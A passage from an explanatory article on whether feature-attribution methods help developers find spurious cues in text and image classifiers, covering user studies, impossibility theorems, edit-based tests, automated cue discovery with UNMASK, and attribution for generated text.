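| Spurious model on tagged images; ideal | Detecting a known cue | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Spurious and normal models on untagged images | Detecting an unknown cue | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Spurious and normal models on tagged images | False alarms | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Normal model on tagged images; ideal | False alarms | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |

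The heatmaps were moderately good at showing a known tag but poor at showing blur, even when the user knew about it. For blur, Adebayo and colleagues report scores of only 0.17 to 0.31 with integrated gradients.

The false alarms are more worrying. On the dog photos, heatmaps from a model that ignored the tag resembled the ideal almost as closely (0.77) as heatmaps from a model that relied on the tag (0.79). A user who saw the tag highlighted would have learned very little about whether their model relied on it.

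For untagged images, a high score would mean that a spurious model's heatmaps look normal. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown tag, but the scores in the table count as weak similarity, so the two models' heatmaps did differ. This difference doesn't identify the tag, and someone with only one model couldn't see it. It is also hard to interpret without knowing how much the heatmaps of two normal models differ.

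Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues criticise these measures in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022). In their test, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 for detecting a known cue, compared with 1 for ideal heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images, so the result seems to depend on the details of the calculation.

Cardozo and colleagues instead trained a classifier to tell from a heatmap whether the model behind it relied on a spurious signal. On pictures of simple shapes, it was right 72% to 83% of the time, where chance is 50%. For pictures that belonged to the signal's class but lacked the signal, it was right at least 84% of the time. They conclude that heatmaps contain a lot of information about unknown cues, often in a form that people can't see. But their classifier learned from the heatmaps of 140 models, half of which relied on the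 same planted signal, and someone looking for a truly unknown cue has no such collection.

### Would people recommend the faulty model?

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals, but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

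| Participants saw | Normal model, uninformed | Spurious model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Spurious model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Among uninformed participants, those who saw heatmaps rated the spurious model 3, while those who saw only predictions rated it 4. The difference was statistically significant, so the heatmaps helped somewhat. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and participants could have given a lower rating without identifying the cue. Informed participants with heatmaps also rated the spurious model 3.

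Only informed participants with concept scores rejected it. These scores measure how strongly a model's output responds to a concept that the user defines with example images, so users can only test for cues they already suspect.

Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings hold for text. The similarity scores certainly don't apply to text, and blur has no close equivalent in a sentence. But their account of what a user has to do applies equally well to text. To find out that a classifier uses ratings, someone must look at reviews that contain ratings, compute attributions for the label those ratings support, and recognise the rating as the important part.

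False alarms are also possible in text. A user who didn't know about the position bias that Kamp and colleagues measured could mistake it for a cue the model relies on.

### Looking for planted words in film reviews

In a small text study, Pezeshkpour and colleagues planted three kinds of cue in IMDB reviews: neutral adjectives, common first names, and pronouns whose gender matched the label. For example, they inserted one of six adjectives into each positive training review that had a suitable place for it. They added the adjectives to both positive and negative test reviews, so a classifier that relied on them would make mistakes.

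Nine graduate students in language processing and machine learning each did three tasks, each with a different cue and a different kind of explanation. In each task, they saw explanations for ten misclassified reviews and could test the classifier on their own texts.

| Explanation | Cues identified | Texts tried | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
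| Highlights from integrated gradients | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Influential training reviews with highlights | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Highlights were much more useful than whole training reviews, which most students soon gave up on. But students with ordinary highlights still missed about two-thirds of the cues, even though the search was easier than usual. They knew there was a cue to find and that it was the presence or absence of particular words, and the test reviews were all ones that the model had misclassified and that could contain the cue.

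With only nine participants, the gap between 31.6% and 47.0% could easily be due to chance. The study also had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show how many cues the students would have found just by trying out texts.

### How people read a highlight

Even a faithful highlight is useful only if people read it correctly. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from reviews, with each word coloured according to a random score. The crowdworkers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The colour was supposed to show this importance, so any other influence on the ratings was a distortion.

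Colour had by far the largest effect on ratings. Ratings also rose with a word's length up to about eight characters, perhaps because longer words have a larger coloured area. Ratings were higher for words with strong positive or negative sentiment, and lower for words in long sentences. People also gave higher ratings as the experiment went on.

Some participants' comments show how people can discount a cue they did not expect. One participant rated a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because they couldn't see why it would matter. People might also underrate a highlighted slash in "7/10", and its short length would make it look even less important.

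Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task. A word's grammatical role affected its rating, and numbers and time expressions such as "today" got the highest ratings after accounting for colour and other factors. The researchers suggest this is because such words matter more when judging facts. The English sentiment study found no effect of grammatical role, so people don't always overrate numbers.

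In a third study, with 60 participants and real scores from integrated gradients, Schuff and colleagues compared colours with bar charts. Every word's bar had the same width, which removed the effect of word length, but most of the other distortions remained. Adjusting the colours to compensate for the predicted errors removed the drift over time but produced a new distortion tied to word length. Bar charts are worth using for short tokens like digits, but they can't stop people from substituting their own opinion of which words matter.

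### Explaining away a strange result

People can also see the evidence of a fault and find a reason to ignore it. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted income from census data, along with charts of how it used each feature. The researchers had planted several faults, such as changing the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions spike at that age.

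The researchers then asked about the relationship between age and income, which pointed participants to the right chart. Only four of the 11 expressed any doubt about it. One participant noticed that age 38 had the largest positive effect and wrote: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

On average, participants noticed 2.5 of six issues, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. Most noticed that data from 1994 might be out of date and that 20 errors were too few to show how to improve the model. No more than four participants noticed any one of the faults planted in the data.

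Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 data scientists. Some saw charts with labels scrambled so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence that the model was reasonable, but they rated its readiness for deployment about as highly as the others did. About two-thirds of all participants rated it favourably.

Using several attribution methods doesn't necessarily help. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they often saw methods disagree about the same prediction. In a separate survey, 14 people said they ran into this problem at work. Seven of them used personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no way to decide. Only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful.

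Krishna and colleagues also showed people pairs of conflicting explanations for predictions of whether a defendant would reoffend. About a third of the reasons they gave for choosing one explanation over the other were that it better matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is a bad way to discover unsuspected cues. If one method highlights "superb" and another highlights a slash, a developer who follows intuition will choose the first and discard the only evidence of something unexpected.

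*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) reports the most negative result. In its experiment, 119 machine learning practitioners answered multiple-choice questions about an income model, using either ordinary data-analysis tools alone or those tools plus one of four interpretability tools. The group without interpretability tools got 59% right and took about 20 minutes. The group with SHAP got 42% right in under five minutes, and the other three groups did about as badly.

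The charts seem to have encouraged people to stop at the first plausible answer. But the questions included wrong answers that looked right on the charts, so the experiment may exaggerate the harm. It also used tabular data and questions about a model's general behaviour, so it doesn't directly test whether highlights help people find cues in text.

### Cues that don't belong to any one word

Some cues would be hard to spot even for a careful reader with perfectly faithful scores. Suppose a classifier labels a sentence "neutral" whenever it has at least 12 tokens. In a 12-token sentence, deleting any token changes the label, so leave-one-out gives every token a score of 1. In a 15-token sentence, deleting one token changes nothing, so every token scores 0, while Shapley values give each token 1/15. If the method masks tokens and leaves the length unchanged, every score is 0. In each case,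 all the tokens get the same score, so the sentence is highlighted in one uniform colour, which gives the reader no reason to suspect length.

Word overlap causes a similar problem. An inference classifier may predict that one sentence follows from another if they share most of their words. It would then wrongly predict that "The banker is in a tall building" implies "the banker is tall". Every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, so even accurate highlights could cover the whole second sentence without showing that the classifier relies on the repetition.

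Pezeshkpour and colleagues had more success by highlighting words in influential training examples, where the two sentences share only some of their words. Depending on the version of their method, the top-scoring word appeared in both sentences for 38% to 81% of the test examples, compared with 17% for a random word. A person would still have to notice that the highlighted words were the shared ones.

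They found another cue of this kind by reading influential training examples for a classifier that answers yes-or-no questions about a passage. For questions of the form "Is X the same as Y?", the influential examples tended to share that form. Changing the question to "Is X different from Y?" should reverse every answer, but only 23% of the answers changed. The form of a question is a property of the whole sentence, so an attribution that highlighted the word "same" would at most hint at this cue.

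Attribution can highlight a cue such as "any number at all", but the highlighted token differs from text to text. Suppose a numeral is the top-scoring token in 300 of 1,000 headlines, spread evenly over 30 different numbers, while "this" comes top in 50. In a list of the most frequent top tokens, "this" would have a count of 50 and each number a count of only ten. Counting all the numbers together makes the pattern obvious, but someone has to think of grouping them. It makes sense to count a few broad groups routinely, such as numbers, punctuation, names and words in capitals. A language model can also suggest patterns to check, as in Ravuru and Srivastava's work.

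Pooling scores over many texts has revealed cues that people hadn't suspected. Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained a BERT classifier to detect hate speech and offensive language in tweets, and combined the token rankings from the tweets it got wrong. They left out words from a list of hate-speech terms, since a classifier should use those. The top tokens were the full stop, "you", "@", "the", the colon and "&". Masking one of these changed 7% to 14% of the predictions for tweets that contained it, compared with 1.8% for a random token.

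This is good evidence that the classifier used punctuation, which few people would have thought to check. Some tokens on the list may not be spurious cues, though. Insults are often addressed to someone, so the classifier may reasonably use "you".

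## Do the scores predict what happens when the text is changed?

A developer who sees a high score on "7/10" usually expects the classifier's output to change if the rating changes, while a score near zero suggests that the output will stay the same. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that both inferences can be no better than guessing for a group of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients. They mention a study of cancer trials that made the second inference, concluding from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the trials' measure of survival.

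### Different behaviour, same score

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's scores add up to the model's output for the text minus its output for the baseline (or its average output, if the baseline is a collection of texts). When a model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get if the other features didn't exist.

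Suppose a classifier looks only at a review's star rating, and the baseline contains all five ratings in equal numbers. Because the rating is the only feature, completeness requires the score for a four-star rating to equal the output for four stars minus the average output. The table shows five such classifiers.

| Classifier | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars | Average | Score for 4 stars |
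|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| E | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |

Adding a star to a four-star review leaves A's output unchanged, raises B's and lowers C's, yet the rating's score is 0.3 for all three. The score is 0 for both D and E, although E responds to an extra star exactly as B does. The score depends on the outputs for one and two stars, which are irrelevant to the effect of adding a star to a four-star review. If the outputs are logits, which can take any value, any behaviour around four stars is compatible with any score.

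If a classifier adds the prose's contribution to the rating's, the rating's score stays the same in longer texts because of linearity.

To state the theorem in symbols, let $F_0$ be the set of models with one behaviour (say, an extra star changes nothing) and $F_1$ the set with another (an extra star raises the output). A user sees only the scores $\phi(f)$ and decides that the model is in $F_1$ with probability $h(\phi(f))$. Specificity and sensitivity are the user's worst-case chances of being right about each set:

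$$\text{Spec} = \min_{f \in F_0} \big[1 - h(\phi(f))\big], \qquad \text{Sens} = \min_{f \in F_1} h(\phi(f))$$

The theorem is that

$$\text{Spec} \le 1 - \text{Sens}$$

A user who ignores the scores and flips a coin gets a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5, and one who always answers "$F_1$" gets a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. No way of reading the scores beats these strategies, because each set contains a model with the same scores, $\phi^*$, just as A and B have the same scores in the table. The user has to treat the two models alike, so the specificity is at most $1 - h(\phi^*)$, the sensitivity is at most $h(\phi^*)$, and their sum is at most 1.

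### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem requires a class of models rich enough to include ones that behave in the specified way near the input and follow straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this requirement. These methods give the right answer for linear models, which don't meet it.

The baseline must also include values outside the range of changes the user is asking about. If the baseline is a one-star rating and the question is what happens when four stars become one, the score for classifier A is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8, which is exactly right. A baseline that matches the question therefore helps, but it isn't enough when features interact. The rating had the same Shapley value for the "either" and "both" classifiers, although deleting it flips the label for only one of them.

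The proof assumes continuous features. Bilodeau and colleagues say it would also work for discrete features with more than a few possible values. Such features include ratings, but not the presence or absence of a word.

The main limitation of this theorem is that it is a worst-case result. One badly behaved model in each set is enough to reduce the guarantee to the level of guessing, even if training rarely produces such models. The theorem is consistent with the planted-cue tests, in which integrated gradients with a mask baseline nearly always ranked a single planted token first in BERT, but it means that a user can't assume the same success for a different model or question without further evidence.

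Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at less extreme cases. They proved that, for a family of simple one-variable polynomials with a randomly chosen coefficient, the sign of the score disagrees with the slope of the function 25% to 50% of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five with tabular data such as credit applications and three with images. For each feature they tested, they shifted its value up and down by up to 10% of its range and recorded the network's output. In almost all experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients scores were close to useless for predicting which direction raised the output or whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

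The experiments did not include text. The poor results on images may not carry over to text, because the image features were single pixels, which usually matter less than single words.

The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients, because they don't use a baseline. They correctly predict the effect of a sufficiently small change, but this is little help with text, where the smallest possible edit replaces one token with another.

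In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask more broadly when explanations of models for tabular data are informative. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model might predict for other inputs more than the prediction alone does. Gradients are uninformative if the user knows only that the model is a differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. Both become informative under stronger assumptions, such as limits on the function's steepness and curvature, or on the tree's depth. Without such assumptions, explaining any finite number of inputs doesn't make either method informative.

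Such a limit seems very hard to establish for a language model. But Günther and colleagues think their result may not matter much for debugging. A developer can treat a highlight as a suggestion and check it, whereas someone who receives an explanation of a rejected loan application may have no way to check it.

### Editing the text and comparing outputs

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on changed inputs. They work out how many runs this takes for a single feature. Suppose that the output moves by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere within a distance $\delta$ of the feature's current value, and that the output never changes more than $L$ times as fast as the feature. Then $n$ random tries detect the change with a probability of at least

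$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and never raise a false alarm. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, five tries are enough for 92%. The number grows very quickly with the number of features, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features would take about 20,000 runs. But a rating out of ten has only nine other values, so a developer can try them all.

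To measure a classifier's general behaviour, the developer needs to test many texts. Suppose the developer collects 200 reviews, each containing a rating and an unrelated number, as in "I first saw this 7 years ago". Moving the rating to the other side of the midpoint flips 60 predictions, or 30%. Changing the unrelated number in the same reviews flips 8, or 4%. After subtracting this control, the effect of the rating is 26 percentage points.

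Without the control, the developer would attribute all 30 points to the rating. Some reviews are so close to the boundary between the labels that almost any edit flips them, and a classifier may react to an odd-looking number whatever it refers to. A good control should therefore disturb the text about as much as the real edit does. Here both edits replace one number with another, ideally of the same length in tokens and in a similar position. Deleting a comma would disturb the text too little. If a language model gives varying answers to the same prompt, running the unedited text twice also shows how many labels change without any edit.

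With 200 reviews, the 95% confidence interval for the net effect runs from about 19 to 33 points, or slightly narrower if the control flips mostly the same reviews as the rating does. Unlike an inference from scores, this estimate doesn't depend on assumptions about how the classifier works. It does require a representative sample, and it doesn't cover reviews without ratings.

Counting only flips misses edits that lower a probability, say from 99% to 60%, without changing the predicted label. Recording the change in probability or logit captures these smaller effects. The direction of flips is also worth checking, because lowering a rating should turn positive predictions negative. Flips the other way suggest that something else caused the change.

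An edit test can also check the attribution scores, as long as the test and the scores concern the same output. Nguyen recommends changing only the parts of the input that can receive a score. Nguyen also notes that scores can add up correctly and still do badly on such a test.

### Finding and confirming cues automatically

A developer has to suspect ratings before editing them. UNMASK, the system that Ravuru and Srivastava built, also automates the search for suspects.

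It starts by showing GPT-4o small batches of training examples without their labels and asking for surface patterns, each written as a line of Python that returns true or false for any text. The patterns can therefore describe properties that highlighting can't show, such as "the second sentence is more than 1.5 times as long as the first". For MultiNLI, the inference dataset, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns. A second language model checked that the code matched the descriptions, and the system merged duplicates, which left 172.

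The system then runs every pattern on 5,000 training examples and tests for statistical associations with a label in 70% of the data, correcting for the large number of tests. An association must appear again in the remaining 30%, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5 in both parts. The system groups patterns that tend to occur together, keeps the best one from each group, and selects the top ten.

The screening stage is the first to test the classifier's behaviour. It takes examples that contain the pattern but whose true label differs from the one the pattern suggests, and checks whether the classifier wrongly predicts the suggested label more often than when the pattern is absent. All ten patterns passed for both BERT and RoBERTa, so the stage removed none of them.

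GPT-4o then rewrites examples to remove the pattern while preserving the true label. Running the pattern's code shows whether it is gone. Another language model labels the new text without seeing the intended label, and GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again if the edit fails. The last test compares each original $x_j$ with its rewrite $x_j'$:

$$\Delta p_j = p(y \mid x_j') - p(y \mid x_j)$$

where $y$ is the label associated with the pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as confirmed if the average drop is more than 3 percentage points and is statistically significant. The table gives the results, with the average change for BERT.

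| Pattern | Suggested label | Pairs | Change (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 106 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Sentences share over half their words | Entailment | 188 | −13.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Shared words are over 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 141 | −11.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 93 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
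| Word like "never" or "none" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 152 | −8.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 421 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Opposite absolute words, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 47 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was", then "no" or "none" | Contradiction | 78 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| "And", "but" or "however", then "never" or "always" | Contradiction | 75 | −6.7 | Yes | No |
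| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradiction | 27 | −7.4 | No | No |

Both BERT and RoBERTa relied on word overlap, length, and negation or absolute words. The nine patterns found for BERT are variations on these three cues, so comparing that total with RoBERTa's six exaggerates the difference between the models.

The tenth pattern may have failed only because it had just 27 pairs. Its average effect on BERT was close to that of ordinary negation, which had 421. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that a test with 27 pairs had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed, but they still treat the result as evidence that BERT doesn't use the pattern. It would be more accurate to call BERT's use of the pattern unconfirmed. Two of the patterns that failed on RoBERTa, with 47 and 75 pairs, may also have had too few.

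A bigger problem is the lack of a control edit. BERT had learned from its training data to give the original texts the label that the pattern suggests, so almost any rewrite might slightly lower its probability for that label. Some rewrites also changed the meaning. A human reviewer who audited 50 accepted edits from the inference task found five that had arguably changed the true label, for example by softening "never" to "rarely". If this made BERT's probability fall by 80 points on a tenth of the pairs, that alone would lower the average by 8 points, which is about the size of several effects in the table.

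There is some evidence against this explanation. The same rewrites hardly changed RoBERTa's probabilities for the pattern with "there" and "none", so rewriting doesn't always lower the probability. Still, paraphrasing sentences while keeping the negation would show directly how much of the drop comes from rewriting.

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search and the statistical test on RewardBench2, a dataset for testing reward models, which score responses so that developers can train language models to give better ones. The dataset marks which responses to each prompt are preferred and which are rejected. In its safety questions, responses containing digits were more often rejected, with an odds ratio of 2.38, and apologetic responses were much more often preferred, with an odds ratio of 25.5. These patterns may be connected, because the preferred response to a dangerous request is often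 a short refusal, which usually needs no numbers, while a harmful answer may include quantities or numbered steps.

This part of the work did not test a reward model, so it shows only that digits correlate with rejection in the data. Testing a reward model would require adding or removing digits without changing whether the response is a refusal.

### What the sentiment result means

UNMASK confirmed no patterns in sentiment classification. It could test eight of the ten patterns it selected for the IMDB reviews and five of the ten for SST2, a set of shorter review sentences. Removing the tested patterns changed BERT's probabilities by an average of only 0.67 percentage points on IMDB and 0.26 on SST2.

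Removing a few sentiment words from these patterns probably makes little difference because the edits had to keep the review positive, and a long review contains plenty of other praise. Leave-one-out similarly gives redundant cues a score of zero. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest at one point that models have learned to ignore these sentiment words, but that seems less likely, since it would be strange for a sentiment classifier to ignore "excellent".

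In another experiment that fits this reading, they used a method called LEACE to erase the information about these word patterns from BERT's internal representation of each review. Accuracy on IMDB fell from 92% to 72%. LEACE may also have erased other information about sentiment, so the drop doesn't prove that BERT used those particular words, but it would be surprising if it hadn't.

None of the selected patterns was a rating, so the result has no bearing on the film-rating experiments. A batch of 40 IMDB reviews would have included around five ratings, so GPT-4o had a fair chance to detect them. But its instructions were to find patterns that aren't essential to the task, and it may reasonably have classified ratings as essential.

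Even if UNMASK had selected a pattern such as "contains a rating below 5 out of 10", the measured effect would probably have been fairly small. UNMASK's edits remove a pattern while preserving the label, which for ratings means deleting them. Deleting ratings flipped far fewer labels than inverting them did.

### When an edit changes too much

A language model asked to change one feature of a text often changes others. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied this problem for reward models in *RATE*. They asked GPT-4o to reverse the sentiment of a text and change nothing else, but it also tended to correct typos. When they had responses rewritten twice, first to reverse the sentiment and then to restore it, the reward scores did not return to their original distribution.

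Suppose a reward model starts at 3, adds 2 points for positive sentiment and subtracts 1 for typos. A positive response with typos scores 4. If the negative rewrite also removes the typos, it scores 3, so sentiment appears to add 1 point instead of 2. A negative response with typos scores 2 and its clean positive rewrite scores 5, so here sentiment appears to add 3 points.

Reber and colleagues solve this by comparing the rewrite with a rewrite of the rewrite. In the first case, rewriting the clean negative text to be positive again gives a clean positive text that scores 5. Subtracting 3 gives the correct effect of 2 points. The second case also gives 5 − 3 = 2.

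They prove that this works on average if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and the reward is a sum of separate contributions from these changes and from everything else. If typos lower the reward more in positive responses, for instance, the errors may not cancel. The same idea could serve as a control for UNMASK, by removing a negation from a sentence and then asking for it to be put back.

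Rewrites can also change too little. In one review that Reber and colleagues used, the writer called a film the worst movie and said they had kindly given it a 2 instead of a 1. GPT-4o changed "worst" to "best" but left the 2. A classifier that relies on ratings might not respond to this edit, and a developer could wrongly conclude that the classifier isn't sensitive to sentiment.

A short program can change a rating from "7/10" to "4/10" and leave every other character alone. Rewriting the text with a language model is worthwhile mainly for cues like negation or tone, where changing the cue means rephrasing the sentence.

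Removing several cues together causes a different problem, because the result doesn't show how much each cue contributes. When a text contains more than one confirmed or suspected pattern, UNMASK tries to remove them all in one edit. On a dataset of toxic comments, all ten patterns for BERT passed the test with these joint edits, but exclamations such as interjections did not pass when the edits removed one pattern and preserved the others. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that a joint edit can overstate what any single pattern contributes. A joint edit can also understate a pattern's contribution if the patterns push the output in opposite directions.

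Removing one cue at a time can also mislead, because if two cues are redundant, removing only one barely changes the model's output. A developer who suspects two cues can test the text with both, with each one alone and with neither.

### Training the shortcut away

Once an edit test has confirmed a shortcut, a developer can try to remove it by retraining, for example on data in which the cue doesn't help predict the label. For each pattern, UNMASK groups the training examples by label and by whether they contain the pattern, then takes equal numbers from each group. If negation is equally common in contradictions and other pairs, the classifier gains nothing by relying on negation alone. The developer can retrain either the whole model or only its last layer on these examples.

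Another approach, product of experts, first trains a small model on the cues alone. It then trains the main model in combination with the small one, which encourages the main model to learn what the cues can't explain.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested the retrained inference models on HANS, a test set in which word overlap is misleading. Guessing gets 50% on it. A version of product of experts that gives extra weight to unusual combinations of cue and label raised BERT's accuracy from 52% to 65% and RoBERTa's from 74% to 79%. BERT's accuracy on ordinary test examples fell by no more than 1.2 points.

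HANS has three kinds of example in which the first sentence does not imply the second despite the overlap in words. BERT's accuracy rose on all three, from 10% to 55%, from 1% to 19%, and from 5% to 35%, but it was still wrong most of the time on the last two.

Retraining only the last layer did not help with inference, but it was the best method for toxic comments, where the measure was accuracy on the worst of 16 groups. The groups were defined by the identity a comment mentions and whether it is toxic. Retraining raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59% to 72% but lowered its average accuracy from 92.6% to 91.0%. An earlier study had reached a worst-group accuracy of 70% using groups labelled by hand.

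Confirming the cues first may not have made much difference on this dataset. BERT reached 71.8% when the groups used the nine patterns that had passed the separate edits and 70.7% when they used all ten, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs.

Repeating the edit test after retraining shows whether the model still relies on the cue. On the inference task, retraining with balanced groups reduced the average effect of the edits on BERT by about 60%, so much of the reliance remained. Product of experts reduced it by 52%, with large differences between runs, but did better on HANS. A model can respond less to a cue without getting better at the task, because it also has to learn something more useful to replace the cue.

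Balanced groups would not work for ratings in IMDB. The labels come from the reviewers' ratings, so hardly any positive reviews contain a rating of "3/10". A developer who wants a classifier that uses only the prose could instead delete the ratings from the training reviews. The new classifier might still respond to ratings, because BERT was pretrained on a lot of text before it was trained on film reviews, so the developer would need to test it with the same edits and controls as the old one.

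## What does a score mean when the model writes text?

A classifier reads a review and returns one label, so there is only one output to explain. A language model that writes a summary makes a new prediction for every token, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next prediction. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the probability of the whole answer is

$$P(\text{answer}) = P(y_1 \text{ after } x) \times P(y_2 \text{ after } x, y_1) \times \dots \times P(y_T \text{ after } x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

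The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and everything the model has written so far. Someone who asks what explains the answer may mean one token or all of them, and may want to credit only the prompt or also the text the model has already written. These are different questions, but the highlighted text looks much the same for all of them.

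### Five things to state

Nguyen proposes stating five things with any set of scores for generated text, and calls them together an attribution contract:

- the score that the method explains, such as a token's logit or log-probability
- what stays fixed, meaning that it remains in the input but the method doesn't vary it or give it credit
- the target output, such as one token, a sentence or the whole answer
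- the process by which the model generates text
- the features that can receive credit

Nguyen illustrates this with a model that translates "The dog is black" into French as "Le chien est noir". The table shows three of the questions one could ask about it.

| Setting | Target | Stays fixed | Can receive credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | "noir" | Nothing | The prompt and "Le chien est" |
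| Prompt-conditioned | "noir" | "Le chien est" | The prompt |
| Span-level | "Le chien est noir" | The generated words | The prompt |

In the first setting, most of the credit goes to "Le chien est", since a French sentence that begins this way probably continues with an adjective or a noun. In the second, most of it goes to "black", the word that "noir" translates. The third setting sums the log-probabilities of all the French words, so "dog" should get some credit too, because the model needed it to write "chien".

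The second setting gives only the prompt's direct contribution. The instruction to translate into French may get little credit for "noir", because "Le chien est" already shows that the sentence is in French. But without the instruction, the model would not have written "Le chien est".

The generation process matters because some models don't write from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with masked text and fills it in over several rounds, so one can also ask in which round the model settled on "Paris" as the capital of France. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) measures the prompt's effect at each round by masking the prompt and leaving the tokens generated so far in place, so its method is prompt-conditioned.

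### Credit for the model's own words

Nguyen ran integrated gradients on a small open model's answers to 120 factual questions to see how much these choices matter. In the local next-token setting, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution (ignoring signs), the question received 25%, and the system prompt, which contains general instructions, received 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, much of it to the one that marks the start of the text.

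These scores don't show that the question mattered less than the model's own words. The model wrote those words in response to the question, so part of their 29% may be the question's indirect influence. Nguyen calls this mistaken inference the self-attribution fallacy. The scores can still be accurate about which tokens helped to predict the next one.

Excluding the generated tokens also changed how the prompt tokens ranked. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.63 and shared only about half of their top five tokens. So a developer can't get the prompt-conditioned scores by computing the local ones and hiding the highlights on the generated text.

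The exact percentages probably don't carry over to other uses. The answers had at most 16 tokens, and in a long summary the prompt would share the attribution with far more generated text. Nguyen also used only one attribution method.

### Why this word and not another?

Many features of a text can make a word likely. For example, "noir" has to be an adjective, be masculine to match "chien", and mean black. A single set of scores mixes the evidence for all three requirements.

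Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, separate them by asking why the model wrote one token, $a$, and not another, $b$. The contrastive version of gradient times input is

$$s_i = \nabla_{x_i}\big(f_a - f_b\big) \cdot x_i$$

where $f_a$ and $f_b$ are the logits of the two tokens. A word that raises both logits equally gets a score of about zero. If the alternative to "noir" is the feminine "noire", one would expect the credit to go to "chien". If it is "blanc" (white), the credit should go to "black".

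In the paper's example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary scores usually point to "from", the word just before the prediction, which explains why the verb ends in "-ing" but little else. Contrastive scores point to "dog" when the alternative is "crying" and to "stop" when it is "walking".

Yin and Neubig tested this on sentences where a grammatical rule determines which word is right. In "Katherine can't help herself", for example, the evidence for "herself" over "himself" is "Katherine". They gave each explanation a score of 1 if it ranked the evidence first, 1/2 if second, and so on. For explanations made by erasing one word at a time, the contrastive version raised the average score from 0.61 to 0.65 for GPT-2 and from 0.64 to 0.71 for GPT-Neo, a similar model. Random rankings averaged 0.58 and 0.59, so the ordinary explanations were hardly better than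 chance.

They also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 would choose. The students were right 61% of the time without an explanation, 63% to 64% with ordinary scores and 65% to 66% with contrastive ones. The improvement is small, and both models are old. But contrastive scores take little more compute, and they suit numbers well because the alternative is often obvious. When a model writes a wrong figure, a practitioner can ask why it wrote that figure instead of the right one.

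### Which sentence of the document?

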